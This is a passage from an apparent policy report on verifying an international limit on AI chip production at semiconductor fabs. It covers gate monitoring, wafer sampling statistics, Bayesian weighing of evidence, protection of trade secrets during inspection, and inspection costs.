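Portal monitoring means continuously checking what enters and leaves a site. The best-known precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go inside the trucks or the plants.

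That worked because missiles are large, but a box of wafers fits in the boot of a car. The line in the running example ships about 26 boxes a day. Inspectors at the factory gate would have to check every vehicle and large bag, and they could not open the boxes outside a clean room.

Inspectors would do better to select and examine wafers inside the clean room, then seal each box before it leaves. At the gate, they would check only the seal and box number. Someone at the packager would confirm that the same seals arrived unbroken and count the wafers. Scrap needs the same checks, because an owner could label good accelerator wafers as waste and collect them later.

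The gates would also help inspectors monitor incoming masks, although a complete set is small enough to hide in a van full of other supplies. New fabs could make monitoring easier by having a single exit for wafers and a single entrance for masks. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect.

### How many wafers to sample

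Random samples are the most direct test of what a fab is making. Baker gives a formula for sampling AI chips in data centres, and it works equally well for wafers:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of wafers the fab makes, M is the number that carry accelerators, and p is the desired chance of finding at least one of those M wafers. A randomly chosen wafer carries phone chips with probability 1 − M/N, so the chance that all n sampled wafers do is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Inspectors want to reduce this to 1 − p.

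To have a 90% chance of detecting 4,400 accelerator wafers among 240,000, inspectors would need to sample about 125 wafers a year (−2.303 ÷ −0.0185). The table shows how the required sample size changes with the size of the violation.

| Accelerator wafers in a year | Sample for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 (10,000 accelerators) | 378 | 1,255 | 2,510 |
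| 2,600 (100,000 accelerators made of chiplets) | 64 | 212 | 423 |
| 4,400 (running example) | 38 | 125 | 249 |
| 15,600 (running example at 20% yield) | 11 | 35 | 69 |

The sample of 125 is small because the required sample size depends on the share of accelerator wafers, not the size of the fab. A fab with twice the output and twice as many accelerator wafers would need the same sample. The chiplet row also assumes that inspectors can recognise the small dies, which requires more than measuring their dimensions.

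The wafers that inspectors examine have to come from different boxes. All 25 wafers in a box usually carry the same design, so examining more than one adds almost nothing. Inspectors who examined all 125 wafers in five boxes would have only about a 9% chance of finding an accelerator.

Spreading the sample over the year helps inspectors catch a short burst of production. Sampling ten wafers a month, like opening ten boxes, gives about an 89% chance of catching an owner who makes 4,400 wafers at a steady rate all year. If he makes them all in one month, that month's ten samples alone give a 92% chance.

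Inspectors could still take months to detect accelerator production. If they examine ten wafers a month and production is steady, their chance of detecting it is 17% after one month, 43% after three and 67% after six. By the six-month point, the owner would have started enough wafers for 50,000 accelerators. To have a 90% chance of detection within the first month, inspectors would need to examine 125 wafers that month.

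All these figures hold only if the owner cannot keep any wafers out of the sample. If he withheld half of his accelerator wafers, inspectors who sampled 125 wafers would catch him about 69% of the time. If he withheld nine-tenths, they would catch him 21% of the time. Inspectors therefore gain more from making the sample random than from making it larger.

Inspectors could do this by choosing boxes of wafers by location rather than by product name. At any time, the line holds between 42,000 and 69,000 wafers, in boxes on overhead tracks and in storage racks. An inspector who picks a random rack position and has a robot deliver the box stored there does not have to rely on the owner's list of products. The wafers need not be finished, because the grid of dies appears early in production.

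The IAEA's "mailbox declaration", which Baker describes, could be useful for finished wafers. He suggests that data centres could be required to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that an owner can't always claim that the chips inspectors request have just left. A fab could similarly declare each finished box of wafers and then hold it for three days. About 80 boxes would be waiting at any time, and the owner would not know which ones inspectors would choose.

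### How the evidence adds up

Most signs won't prove by themselves that a fab is cheating, so inspectors need a way to judge how much suspicion each one justifies. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a fab is cheating after inspectors see a sign are the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the sign is at a cheating fab than at an honest one.

Suppose one fab in a hundred is cheating, so the odds that any one fab is cheating are 1 to 99. A sign that is twice as likely at a cheating fab as at an honest one raises those odds to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. A slight rise in electricity use would be no stronger as evidence than this. A sign that is a hundred times as likely at a cheating fab raises the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%.

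Even when a fab shows a strong sign of cheating, the chance that it is cheating may be only about 50%. If one fab in 100 cheats, and the sign appears at every cheating fab and at one in a hundred honest ones, inspectors who check 100 fabs should expect to find it at the one that cheats and at about one that doesn't.

Inspectors can multiply the strengths of several signs together only if the signs are independent both at honest fabs and at cheating ones. Suppose a fab declared for phone chips receives masks for a large die and later sends wafers to a CoWoS-type packager. Assume a cheating fab always shows both signs and an honest one shows each 10% of the time. Each sign is then ten times as likely at a cheating fab as at an honest one.

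| How often an honest fab with the first sign also shows the second | Combined strength | Chance of a violation, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 100 times | 50% |
| 50% | 20 times | 17% |
| 100% (always together) | 10 times | 9% |

An order for router chips might require both a large die and HBM, so finding the second sign after the first would give inspectors little new information. Before combining signs, inspectors should ask whether one innocent event could have caused them all.

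Records can also be linked because they come from the same source. The mask list, the wafer tracking data and the shipping list may all depend on the fab's own production software. If the owner falsifies that software, three records that show nothing wrong give no more assurance than one. Krawec describes how the IAEA compares what a country reports with what its inspectors collect and with other sources, such as news reports and information from other countries. At a fab, the outside evidence would include ASML's service records, the packager's receipts and the HBM makers' sales lists.

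A clean result is also evidence that the owner isn't cheating. If he is cheating as in the running example, a random sample of 125 wafers has a 10% chance of missing it. Inspectors who initially put the chance of cheating at 50% could lower it to about 9% after finding nothing. If they thought a cheating owner had a 30% chance of keeping all his accelerator wafers out of the sample, their estimate would fall only to about 27%.

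The 1% starting point and the strengths of the signs are assumptions. Inspectors could replace some of these assumptions with real figures by recording how often honest fabs show each sign. They should also agree in advance how to respond to each level of suspicion. At around 10%, they might ask for an explanation, and at around 50% they should take a larger wafer sample within hours.

### Protecting trade secrets

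Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors at a sensitive site can learn more than they need for their task. They are optimistic about data centres, where a visitor would see little beyond the building's layout and the hardware. Fabs are more difficult because the choice of machines, the order in which wafers pass through them and the designs of unreleased chips are all valuable, and some inspectors may come from countries with competing chipmakers.

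Nuclear arms inspectors have dealt with similar worries by limiting what they see. Harack and colleagues mention measuring or weighing an object from outside and covering its sensitive parts. They add that negotiators would have to develop equivalent methods for AI hardware before or during the talks.

For wafers, the simplest equivalent is to measure only the size of the dies. A camera could find the lanes between them and display only their width and height. The owner would worry that the camera secretly stored images, and the inspectors would worry that the owner had tampered with it. To ease both worries, each side could choose one of several identical cameras at random to take apart, and the inspectors could test the one in use on wafers with known die sizes.

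Die size alone would catch the owner in the running example, but it would miss some other violators. The table lists four levels of access, from least to most revealing.

| What inspectors may examine | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Width and height of the die | Large dies at a fab declared for phone chips | Chiplets, accelerators at a fab that makes gaming chips |
| Contact spacing along the die's edges | Connections for HBM | Accelerators without HBM, some chiplets |
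| Coarse infrared image | One compute block that repeats across the die | The difference between gaming and AI chips |
| Design file | Every shape on the chip | The chip's performance |

Inspectors could start at the first level and ask for the next only when the result did not match the declaration. This would protect most designs most of the time. It would fail with chiplets, though, because dies the size of a phone processor would never trigger the next level.

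Checking a few wafers by infrared regardless of die size would help only a little. If inspectors imaged 13 of their 125 wafers a year, they would have about a 13% chance of finding at least one of the 2,600 chiplet wafers in the table above. They would need 212 images for a 90% chance. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on the packaging line and HBM records to catch chiplets if an agreement allowed them to see only die sizes.

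Design files need the strictest protection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could evaluate chip designs under strong information security. A similar group could settle disputes about a single die, and this would expose far fewer files than a routine review.

Scanner logs can be limited in the same way. Inspectors need the time, machine, wafer and mask, but not the light dose or focus settings, which a competitor would find more useful. During visits, the factory could use cloth or panels to cover machines that are not on the list of essential equipment, as long as inspectors could confirm that no scanner was underneath.

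### Contamination and cost

People shed particles that can ruin chips, so fab owners would have good reason to keep inspectors away from open wafers. In modern fabs, robots already move wafers in sealed boxes, and measurement machines photograph them to look for defects. Inspectors could watch from behind a window while a robot put a wafer they had chosen into one of these machines or under their own camera. If they used the fab's machine, they would first need to test it with a wafer they had brought themselves.

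Even if every sampled wafer had to be discarded, the loss would be small. In the running example, a sample of 125 wafers is 0.05% of the year's output and is worth about $1.9 million at an assumed $15,000 per wafer.

Stopping production would cost much more, about $10 million per lost day at the same price. Baker notes that a yearly stocktake at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks and tends to require a shutdown. A two-week stop would cut a fab's annual output by nearly 4%. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's production without interrupting it, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. An agreement should therefore avoid any check that requires emptying the production line.

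Staff would be a smaller expense. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so posts at two gates and in the clean room would take about 15. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, so covering them all would take up to about 300 inspectors. An agreement that also covered fabs declared for phone, car or memory chips would need more, and those are the fabs that could secretly switch to AI chips.

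After a few years without problems, inspectors could use fewer gate staff and do full mask counts less often. The IAEA similarly inspects declared nuclear plants less often once it has concluded that a country with an Additional Protocol has no secret ones. Chip inspectors should be slower to reduce the wafer sample, because it is cheap and an owner can switch products in any month.
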